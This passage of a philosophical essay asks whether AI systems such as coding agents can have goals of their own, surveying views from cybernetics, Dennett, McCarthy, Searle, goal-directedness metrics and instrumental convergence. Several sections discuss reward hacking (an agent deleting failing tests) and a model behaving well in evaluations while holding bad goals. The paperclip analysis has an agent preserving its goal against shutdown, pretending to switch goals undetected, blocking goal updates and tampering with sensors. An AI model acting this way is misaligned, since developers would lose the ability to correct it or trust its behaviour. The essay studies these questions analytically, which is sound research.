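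The burden of proof should normally depend on the claim. If someone says that no machine could ever have goals, it is fair to ask what the obstacle is. Jaeger has named one, and the argument can then be about whether it matters. A claim that a particular program has goals still needs evidence, even if machines and organisms lie on one spectrum.

### From organisms to software

Even if every organism belongs on one continuum, it doesn't follow that software does too. Organisms form a continuous series because they share common ancestors and offspring usually differ only a little from their parents, but no such series connects a bacterium to a language model.

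Hybrids such as cyborgs and hybrots, which are robots controlled by living nerve cells, are supposed to fill this gap, but combining two things doesn't show that they are alike. A boundary can combine hedge and brick wall in any proportion, even though only the hedge grows. A critic can say that in a being of half cells and half circuits, the cells provide the goals and the circuits help to carry them out.

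Levin imagines people discovering computer chips and wires under their skin. Many would feel that they had lost something essential. He thinks they should instead conclude that chips and wires can support a rich inner life, since they already know they have one. Such a discovery would be very good evidence for that conclusion. Replacing only some of a person's nerve cells with a circuit would give weaker evidence, though still of some value. If the person kept their plans and ambitions, then the work those cells had done didn't require living tissue.

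Either result would apply to circuits that do what nerve cells do. A coding agent wasn't built to replace nerve cells, so it would need a separate test.

Levin says that when he presses people who claim machines are nothing like life, some narrow the claim to machines *made so far*. He largely agrees with the narrower claim, but expects such claims to become outdated very soon. His argument is therefore mainly about what engineers could build, and on present machines he is closer to his opponents than the title of his essay suggests.

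Levin also says that people resist the idea of a continuum because they are insecure about what makes humans special and fear that there isn't enough compassion to go round. That may be true of some readers, but people can have bad motives for a correct belief, so his explanation doesn't help to decide whether there is a line between machines and organisms.

### Thermostats, toasters and rocks

Levin says a heating engineer should think of thermostats as having "nano-goals". If a thermostat has tiny goals, a toaster may have even tinier ones, and the scale may be too broad to be useful.

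Under the feedback account, a toaster with a timer is like a clock and has no purpose of its own, because nothing about the bread corrects it. A toaster with a sensor that measured browning would have one. Unlike Andreessen's line, the one Rosenblueth and colleagues drew separates some machines from other machines.

Levin's spectrum begins with passive matter, so it includes toasters. He warns that if we are too sure rocks are inanimate, we won't look for memory or learning in non-living materials. Andreessen could therefore agree that AI is on the spectrum and point out that his toaster is too.

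A defender would reply that something's position on the spectrum still matters, just as thermometers are useful even though ice has a temperature too. But people agree on what a degree is, and two good thermometers in the same glass of water give the same reading. The spectrum of minds has no such unit. Pezzulo and Levin admit that the formal tools for measuring intelligence in this broad sense "remain to be fully developed", and that the result depends on who is observing and what they choose to look at.

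They also don't want to call every computation intelligent. Their example is a "for loop", a few lines of code that go through a list of numbers one by one. It may not have the flexibility that James's definition requires, but they would test it before deciding. They say that even some sorting programs, which put items in order, can work around defects and may show abilities directed towards goals that aren't written into the algorithm.

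That last claim matters for learned goals because it suggests that a program could pursue something nobody wrote into it. It also needs careful testing. Water running downhill flows round a stone, but we don't usually say that it was trying to reach the sea. An observer who calls a side effect a goal should be able to predict what the program will do better than someone who knows only its code.

Persuadability is hard to judge in chatbots. A user can change what a chatbot does by explaining a reason in plain English, which is how people influence one another. At face value, that puts the chatbot near the human end of the spectrum, well above a dog. But it learned from text in which people respond to reasons, so it might reproduce the response with little understanding of the reasons. Seeing that persuasion works isn't enough to tell, so a researcher would also have to vary the reasons, include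 bad ones that sound like good ones, and check whether the effect lasts when the conversation moves on. Pezzulo and Levin recommend tests of this type, including controls designed to expose a system's weaknesses and a close look at how it fails.

### Many dimensions instead of one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence doesn't fit on a single spectrum from less to more. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Many goals and environments are possible, and a system may be very good with some and very bad with others. Any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no choice of weights is uniquely correct.

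The same thing happens if we try to rank systems by how far they have goals of their own. Suppose we give a coding agent 9 out of 10 for the range of tasks it can take on and 1 for maintaining itself, and give a bacterium 1 and 9. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with better ones. If the range of tasks counts for 70% of the total, the agent gets

0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6

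and the bacterium gets 3.4. If self-maintenance counts for 70% instead, the two totals change places. Someone who thinks like Jaeger will choose the second weighting, and someone who worries about what coding agents might do will probably choose the first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its mixture of strengths and weaknesses is so unlike a human's. In one of their examples, changing a picture in a way too small for a person to see can make an image-labeling program give an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that such programs understood nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence in general, any more than an optical illusion shows that people do. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't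 show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with it in humans.

This objection applies more to placing systems on a single line than to using a shared framework. Pezzulo and Levin already suggest measuring systems along several axes, including flexibility, the ability to take on entirely new kinds of problem, and autonomy, which includes maintaining and protecting one's own goals. They expect organisms to score well on autonomy however they score on the other axes. A present AI system may be very flexible while depending on people for its objectives, and separate axes let us describe both facts without weighing one against the other.

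A cognitive light cone measures how large a goal is but not whose it is, so the separate axis for autonomy is important. A coding agent that spends sixteen hours repairing software on computers in several countries may be pursuing a goal with a longer reach than anything a dog attempts, but a user gave it the job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that an AI's makers impose its goals, unlike those of an organism that maintains itself. They list this among the things that make AI strange and don't argue for it at length. Their claim is true of specified objectives but may not be true of learned goals.

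Their comparison with the octopus may be more useful here. People find it hard to work out what an octopus is trying to do because its way of life is so different from ours. But an octopus is still an animal that has to find food and a mate, while AI needs neither. If an AI did pursue a goal of its own, the people watching it could easily miss it.

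## Whether a goal depends on what a system does or on what it is

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has a goal. One may think a machine has a goal whenever treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. The other may think a goal also requires a certain internal organisation or certain physical properties, and that a machine without them only appears to have a goal. They are likely to disagree about thermostats and coding agents for the same reason.

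### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that even a thermostat has beliefs. A programmer's blog, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), lists three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK).

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy proposed that saying a machine wants something is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. A thermostat is easy to describe this way, but the description is most useful for systems whose workings we don't fully know.

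That can include a program whose complete code an engineer can read. She usually can't observe its exact state at a given moment, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. But if she works out that a booking program falsely believes a flight is full, she knows roughly where to look for the fault.

The philosopher John Searle thought it was absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs. In 1980 he wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. He saw no principled way to grant beliefs to thermostats but not to stomachs, since someone could describe digestion as information processing too. He thought a mind depends on the causal properties of the brain, which a machine doesn't acquire just by running a program. He accepted that we would naturally credit a robot with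 a mind if it behaved exactly like a person, but he thought we should stop once we learned that a program accounted for everything it did.

McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he attributed beliefs only to systems best described as having them, not to telephones and light switches. He gave the example of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs arithmetic to count one apple, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

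The candle example is good because the child can now predict something she has never seen, but it doesn't answer Searle's question about what makes a belief real. McCarthy thought such questions require too much precision. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he wrote that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He had a similar view of statements about what would have happened. Two ski instructors can settle whether a student would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees because they share a theory of skiing, without having to imagine a whole alternative world.

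### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett made prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", if we can predict and explain its behaviour by assuming it has certain beliefs and desires and working out what would be rational for it to do. People often predict a chess program's moves this way. They assume that the program wants to win, so they expect it to take an undefended queen.

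Dennett contrasts this with two other ways to predict a thing's behaviour, which Abel and colleagues summarise. With the physical stance, we work from its physical properties, such as the resistance of a toaster's heating wire. With the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we expect the toast to pop up when the timer runs out.

One objection is that goals then depend on who is watching. A Lancaster University course page, *The intentional stance*, discusses Dennett's example of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They don't need to credit us with beliefs, so perhaps we have none from their point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing real patterns. For example, a woman may reach her dentist by car, by train or on foot. The Martians could calculate each journey, but they wouldn't see what the three have in common unless they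 understood that she wants to get there.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses a similar definition for economics and AI governance. It calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. If engineers gradually turned a simple mechanism into an intelligent robot, Korinek and Balwit would expect no particular threshold at which it became an agent. The same robot could also count as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when somebody recycles it.

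### Scoring a toaster

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a toaster receives thin and frozen slices equally often. Thin slices need two minutes, frozen slices need four, and the toaster has only these two settings. The goal being tested is browned toast.

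To apply the measure, we build a predictor that assumes the toaster is pursuing this goal, perhaps unreliably. For each slice, the predictor gives probability *p* to the heating time that would brown it, and 1 − *p* to the other. We then choose the value of *p* that best fits what the toaster does, so that a clumsy system still gets some credit. If the toaster picks the right time in a fraction *q* of cases, the best value of *p* is *q*, and the score in bits is

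*q* × log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *q*) + 1

The first two terms give the predictor's average log-probability for the toaster's choices. The 1 comes from subtracting the average for random guessing, which is −1 when there are two options.

A fixed timer browns one kind of slice and spoils the other, so it is right half the time and scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) + 1 = 0. A toaster with a perfect browning sensor is always right, so the predictor makes no mistakes and the score is 0 + 1 = 1. A toaster with a poor sensor that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75 × (−0.415) + 0.25 × (−2) + 1, or about 0.19.

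| Toaster | Goal to test | How often it succeeds | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | Browned toast | 50% | 0 |
| Poor sensor | Browned toast | 75% | 0.19 |
| Perfect sensor | Browned toast | 100% | 1 |
| Perfect sensor, connected backwards | Browned toast | 0% | 1 |
| Fixed timer | Two minutes of heat | 100% | 1 |

The toaster with the backwards sensor ruins every slice but still gets the maximum score, because it has to detect the type of bread to get it wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that people could give such a system a negative score if they prefer.

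The last row is a bigger problem because any machine that behaves predictably will score perfectly if the goal is to do whatever it does. A timer that always runs for two minutes, for example, is perfectly directed at running for two minutes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend testing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, and say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. Somebody also has to choose which goals to test, so a system that pursues a goal nobody thought of may get a misleadingly low score.

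Easy goals also produce low scores. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff while wind pushed it off course. When more squares counted as the goal, the score for that goal fell, even though the agent chose its moves perfectly. This is because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to succeed.

The measure can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones either. If a toaster's final goal were to please the person at breakfast, its choices might affect her pleasure only through the toast's colour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the system scores at least as high for the means as for the end. Somebody studying the toaster's choices might reasonably conclude that it cared about colour for its own sake.

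### Does the sensor toaster have a goal?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines goals in terms of feedback, and on that account the toaster has a goal. Jaeger would disagree because the toaster has no autopoiesis, meaning that it does not produce and maintain itself. Searle would presumably treat the toaster like the thermostat, which he says has no beliefs.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the sensor measures how dark the surface is, and somebody puts in a frozen slice of dark rye. If the toaster's goal is browned toast, it should heat the slice for four minutes. But given how the sensor works, we would expect it to stop after two, because the bread already looks dark. The toaster was always responding to dark surfaces, which with white bread had the same result as aiming for browned toast.

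MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem. Their score describes behaviour in the situations tested, and it can change a great deal when conditions change. They suggest that researchers may be able to find a system's true goals by intervening, as we did with the rye, or by working out what happens inside the system. Looking inside is difficult with neural networks because the methods for interpreting them are still at an early stage.

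It seems fair to say that the toaster has a very simple goal, to heat the bread until it looks dark, but saying so doesn't help anyone who understands the sensor. Developers can't read a coding agent's weights to predict which files it will edit, but if they assume it is trying to make the tests pass, they may correctly predict the outcome of thousands of different repairs.

### How hard language models try

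The toaster score doesn't separate trying from succeeding. A system that pursues browned toast with a bad sensor scores poorly, however consistently it uses the sensor. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that somebody has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − chance result) / (best result its abilities allow − chance result)

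A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it isn't very good at the task.

They tested this in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically around a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres but actually averages 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

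To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block, and then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Their other tasks were:

- dividing blocks of known height into two towers that were as equal as possible
- building the two towers in an environment that randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia
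- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it didn't, and it built a worse tower as a result.

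Ability alone didn't explain the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build. The researchers found that losing track of longer conversations didn't account for the drop. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

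The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar when Everitt and colleagues made a tower fall down partway through and measured how much the models rebuilt. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the evidence comes from one kind of toy world, and the models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026.

The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either habit would make it stop measuring early, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A low score could mean that a model doesn't pursue goals strongly, or that it is also pursuing a goal it learned in training.

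### Choosing a frame of reference

All these measurements require somebody to choose a goal to test. Abel and colleagues argue that choices like this are unavoidable, because whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. They start from a standard account with four conditions, and argue that an observer has to make a decision before applying any of them:

- An agent has a boundary. When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. We could similarly draw the boundary of a coding agent around the model alone, or include its tools.
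- An agent is the source of its actions. We don't usually say that a wall acts when a wrecking ball knocks it over, because the push came from the ball. But what counts as the source depends on which causes we include in our account.
- An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees fits the goal of calling for 20 degrees, and we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock.
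- An agent adapts. A program that follows one fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes. We can call it adaptive or not, depending on what kind of change we have in mind.

It is a mathematical result that a goal which gives no reward for any action fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

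A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. A ship may move at ten knots relative to the water and eight relative to the shore, but two sailors who both measure against the shore will get the same speed. Physicists know how to convert one speed into the other. Nobody has worked out an equivalent conversion for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of their frames to future work.

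Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Assuming that a chess program has the goal of checkmate helps a great deal in predicting its moves, whereas the rock's supposed goal doesn't help predict what the rock will do. They themselves mention Dennett's test of usefulness as one possible way to choose between frames.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think that agency is something people settle through their dealings with one another, not a property of an individual system. They point out that a company may benefit if the public sees its model as an agent, because people may then blame the model instead of the company. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company calls its model an agent, but it doesn't show that treating the model as one gives bad predictions.

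### Two networks with the same behaviour

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, asks what would make a goal matter to the system itself. She describes an experiment with animats, simple simulated organisms each controlled by a network of at most eight on-off elements. Blocks fell towards each animat, which had to catch those one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. The researchers evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, with random mutations, and animats that did the task better were more likely to reproduce. Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

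Albantakis compares two of these perfect networks. In the feedforward network, signals travel only one way, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the integrated network, two hidden elements also send signals to each other. An observer could predict either animat's success by assuming it is trying to catch the small blocks.

She argues that only the integrated network contains a causally autonomous entity, which includes the two hidden elements but not the sensors or motors. She describes the feedforward network as a cascade of switches. An observer can group some of the switches and call them an agent, but nothing in the network makes that grouping better than any other.

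Her argument uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ, which is roughly the information the system would lose about its own past and future states if we divided it at its weakest point. A purely feedforward system has a Φ of 0, because at least one part receives nothing back from the rest. An entity's boundary lies where Φ is highest. If this is right, at least one of the choices in Abel and colleagues' frame isn't up to the observer.

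But the theory is controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, a label that others rejected. It is also difficult to test by experiment. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task, so no test of behaviour alone could detect what the integrated network is supposed to have. Evolution did tend to produce more integrated networks when the task required more memory. She says this is because integrated networks need fewer elements and connections, which is a practical advantage whether or not they have goals.

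Albantakis thinks animats, including the integrated one, are still a long way from having goals of their own. Her comparison shows that two systems can do a task equally well with very different internal organisation. To conclude that this difference matters for having goals, we would also have to accept the theory.

### What each side has to accept

People who judge by behaviour have to accept that very simple machines have very simple goals. McCarthy was happy to, and it does little harm as long as nobody draws large conclusions from it. They also have to say that two systems have the same goals if they would behave alike in every possible situation, even if one of them is an enormous cascade of switches. But they can never observe every situation, and an untested one may reveal a failure, as when somebody tried rye in the toaster that had worked perfectly with white bread.

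If having a goal depends on a system's make-up, we could know everything the system does, and would do, without knowing whether it has any goals. People who hold this view must also say which part of the make-up matters. Searle points to the causal properties of brains, Albantakis to integration and Jaeger to self-production, and these criteria could give different answers about the same system. Suppose doctors discovered that a friend's brain used only feedforward connections. If goals require integration, she has never had one, even though she planned a career and raised children, and most people would reject the theory rather than accept that conclusion.

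People can also look inside a system to predict its behaviour, which does not require believing that goals need any particular material or organisation. An engineer, for example, can examine how the toaster's sensor works to predict what the toaster will do with rye.

### Risk and moral status

If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the customer loses that test whether or not the agent is an integrated entity. Risk depends on what a system does, including in situations nobody has tried yet, so a good record offers only limited reassurance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success in evaluations becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to behave well.

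A contributor to *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, accepts the intentional stance as an account of how people think about agents but doesn't think it can support arguments about AI risk. The contributor thinks those arguments need something else, such as details of how a system works or evidence about trends. Another comment suggests we could require that a description of a system's goals also predict its behaviour in new situations. The two views are close in practice, because making reliable predictions about new situations probably requires knowing something about how the system works.

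In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that a being must be conscious for us to owe it moral concern for its own sake, but they don't think basic agency requires consciousness. They even leave open the possibility that a future machine could act on moral principles without being conscious.

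Formosa and colleagues deny that today's AI systems have even basic agency, and call their goal-directedness "more apparent than real" because these systems work within objectives that people programmed. Goals that a system learns don't fit that description, but Formosa and colleagues may still be right about consciousness. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed can't affect anything around her, so she would score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, but her doctors still have a duty to treat her pain. A coding agent might score very high on the same measure without feeling anything.

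Some philosophers think it is good for someone to get what they want, whether or not they feel anything about it. If they also define wanting by how a system tends to act, they will find it hard to deny that a machine's behaviour is relevant to what we owe it.

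## Whether a goal that came from outside can be a system's own

Someone can accept that a coding agent has goals and still deny that they are its own. A company built the agent for a purpose and a user gives it tasks, so perhaps it only carries out other people's goals. The usual reply is that humans didn't choose their deepest goals either. Evolution made them want food and company, and their upbringing supplied much of the rest.

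### Oaks and beds

Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature from things that people make. An oak grows, feeds itself and produces more oaks because of the kind of thing it is, so these ends are intrinsic to it. A bed's end is to give somebody a place to sleep, which is extrinsic because it depends on a carpenter having arranged the wood that way and on people continuing to use it as a bed. The wood keeps its own nature and can still burn or rot.

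Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the distinction to AI. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but it has no natural tendency to answer customers' questions. People impose that end through design, training and deployment, and Fourie considers it extrinsic, like the bed's. He adds that an AI system can have several imposed ends at once, since the developer may have rewarded one thing while the company selling the system wants another and the user wants a third.

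An imposed end also creates requirements. Nothing in the nature of wood makes it flat and stable, but a bed has to be both. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that some things are necessary given a certain end. Fourie uses it to explain instrumental goals. If developers reward a system for making long plans and then run it where computing power is scarce, it may need to get more, although nobody gave it that goal. Other unintended behaviour is more like an accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

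So Fourie, unlike Kaplan, doesn't regard such behaviour as a bug that engineers can remove. He recommends managing it, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans. "Necessity" may be too strong a word, though, because a system that is short of computing power can often request more or do a slightly worse job, whereas a bed can't do without a flat surface.

Fourie's account fits specified objectives well, but a coding agent that has learned to aim only for passing tests is as much a problem for him as it was for Jaeger. The goal came from outside, but neither the developers nor the users had it as an end. Fourie could call it a by-product of the ends they imposed, and he says that words like "pursuit" only describe how the system functions. But a by-product that nobody wanted is not its makers' end, even if it isn't the machine's own either.

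### Evolution and training

Training, like the evolution that produced the honeybee's sting, keeps whatever does well by some measure. Neither process writes a goal into the system, so the resulting goal can differ from the measure.

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, distinguish goals from rewards. They define a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent wants to bring about by its own actions. Getting more reward isn't a goal in this sense, because it doesn't specify any state that would count as success. They propose that an agent forms goals as abstractions from its rewards. In one experiment, the reward depended only on how much things stood out visually. The learning system came to represent objects as things to reach for, learned to detect its own hand and began reaching. The researchers had set out to study reaching, so the result didn't surprise them,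 but the reward did not specify reaching.

Training also differs from evolution in several ways:

- Evolution changes genes, which help to build a brain that then learns for decades. Training changes a network's weights directly, so it does some of the work of evolution and some of the work of upbringing.
- Evolution produced bodies that need food whatever their owners think about it. A network has no such needs.
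- Developers can examine the result and train the system again if they don't like it.
- Developers want something from the system, whereas evolution has no purpose.

The argument that an artefact's ends belong to its makers depends on this last difference. Dog breeding is a good test of the argument because breeders deliberately select for what they want. Shepherds bred collies to herd their sheep. But when a young collie in a garden tries to round up the children, it is natural to say that the dog wants to do this, even though no shepherd wants it to. So a goal can belong to an animal even though people deliberately selected for it.

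A follower of Aristotle could answer that a collie is alive and already had ends of its own before breeders added another. That is a fair answer, but it implies that a machine's goals aren't its own because the machine isn't alive, rather than because they came from outside. The dispute then returns to Jaeger's argument about self-maintenance.

If an outside origin isn't enough to rule out ownership, an account of ownership has to rely on something else as well.

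### Frankfurt's addicts

People sometimes have a desire that they don't regard as their own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this without asking where the desire came from. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person may also want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Sider calls this a second-order volition in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*.

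Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants not to act on it, so when he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a desire he rejects. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, says that Frankfurt also counted children and all non-human animals as wantons. It objects that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person.

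On this view, a mother's love for her children can be fully her own even if evolution explains it, provided she wants it to guide her. A machine would have to meet the same standard. Unlike an ordinary chess program, it would need some representation of its own tendencies and a preference about which should win, and that preference would have to affect what it did.

A language model is harder to judge, since it may write that it disapproves of cheating on tests only because developers rewarded similar sentences. Researchers could give a coding agent a tool that hides the tests until the agent has finished writing the code. If the agent used the tool on many different jobs without prompting, it would be limiting its own opportunity to cheat, much as an addict does when he asks a friend to lock up his money. If it condemned cheating whenever someone asked but never used the tool, there would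 be little reason to think the condemnation expressed a preference that guided its behavior.

Even a good result wouldn't settle the matter, because the second-order preference also came from somewhere. Developers train their models' values and could presumably train a model to endorse whatever goals they gave it. A cult can do something similar to its members. If we doubt that the members' endorsement is really their own, we are judging it by how it came about after all, and we need to know which origins are acceptable.

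### A history of one's own

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use history differently. They call an agent's behaviour authentic if it relates to what that individual has experienced and learned. A cat's habit of pushing glasses off the table is up to the cat in a way that shedding hair is not. A Mars rover can do remarkable things by itself, but people decided whether and how it explores. They chose this standard partly because it doesn't require life or consciousness. In 2024 they judged that the best language models weren't yet agents, though they thought a model combined with other components might become one.

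A coding agent that keeps notes between jobs partly meets the standard. It might avoid a software library because the library once broke a customer's website, while another copy of the same model keeps using it. But this is a difference in methods, and any final goal the agent learned in training is in the weights, which thousands of copies may share. Whether training counts as part of an agent's individual history depends on whether the individual is the model or the single running copy.

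Kant had a more demanding idea of autonomy, in which an autonomous agent gives itself the law it acts on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't use this standard because they think it presupposes consciousness. But one part of it, whether a machine could replace the final goal it started with, can be examined separately.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

According to the standard argument, a rational agent would not change its final goal. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips. It expects to make 100 if it keeps this goal, and 10 if it adopts the goal of making staples, because it would then spend most of its time on staples. It judges both options by its current goal, so it chooses the one that yields more paperclips and keeps that goal. With the new goal it might make 1,000 staples and fully achieve that goal, but staples have no value under its current one.

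*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a proof for agents that modify themselves only if the change is a strict improvement by their present standard. Such an agent will never change its goal. The result depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three designs. In the paperclip example they give different answers:

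| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to staples | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, knowing that a new goal would change its behaviour | 100 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| By its present goal, without realising that its behaviour would change | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |

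If the last design could choose its goals freely, it would adopt whichever was easiest to achieve and stop doing useful work.

Even an agent of the first kind may switch if keeping its goal is dangerous. Suppose there is a 95% chance that people will shut it down if it still wants paperclips. Keeping the goal is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the 10 it would get by switching. Switching is better whenever the chance of shutdown is above 90%. But pretending to switch would be even better for the agent if it went undetected, so developers need a way to tell a real change from a pretended one.

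Southan, Ward and Semler reject the standard argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They say that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up the goal of making paperclips will make fewer of them, but by then it no longer has that goal. They conclude that the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

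Critics in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the paper was wrong about when to look for the mistake. One of them gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she is preventing one.

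The critics seem right about any agent that cares how the wall will look on the second day. Southan replied that an agent could have a final goal without caring about it in this way. One commenter doubted that this would be a goal, since someone who says her goal is to finish a report but has no desire to finish it doesn't really have that goal. Southan also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. So the paper is more a challenge to assumptions about what rationality requires than a prediction that machines will change their goals.

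### When the world turns out to be different

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that an agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it believes about the world. He therefore rejects the standard argument's assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world, so that the agent can learn a great deal without any effect on the goal.

Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a powerful AI is about to turn everything into paperclips, including all the paper and everyone who might use it. If the AI decided that objects nobody could ever clip anything with weren't paperclips, it would have a reason to stop. A more technical definition, giving the alloy and exact shape, would help, but Totschnig points out that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. People today would hardly know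 how to follow an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

De Blanc (2011) gives a more precise version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and its designers may define its goal in terms of that model. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* compares this to a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the aims that depended on it.

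De Blanc also tried a possible solution on a very small example. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. His program looked for the best match between the two models by comparing what happens when the agent moves and what it sees. In the best of ten runs, each end matched the same end in the old model, and the new middle square matched the two old middle squares about equally. The right-hand end therefore kept a value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

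Other goals don't translate so neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same match would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent would then place some value on a square that nobody had considered when setting its goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the agent's theories change. But designers usually care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors.

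Designers could instead build the agent to update its goal as its model improves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent might then try to block the updates, because they could lead to less of what it wants now. The paperclip example involves the same calculation. But if the agent freezes its goal's definition and later finds that the definition makes no sense, it still has to decide what it was trying to preserve.

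Totschnig treats reinterpreting a goal as equivalent, for practical purposes, to determining one's own. That seems right in some cases but not others. A doctor who learns that a treatment is harmful and stops using it hasn't changed her goal of curing patients. The agent in the corridor hasn't changed its goal either. The paperclip case is less clear, because the original goal may not settle how to interpret it, in which case whatever the AI decides will partly be its own addition.

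### Understanding a goal and rejecting it

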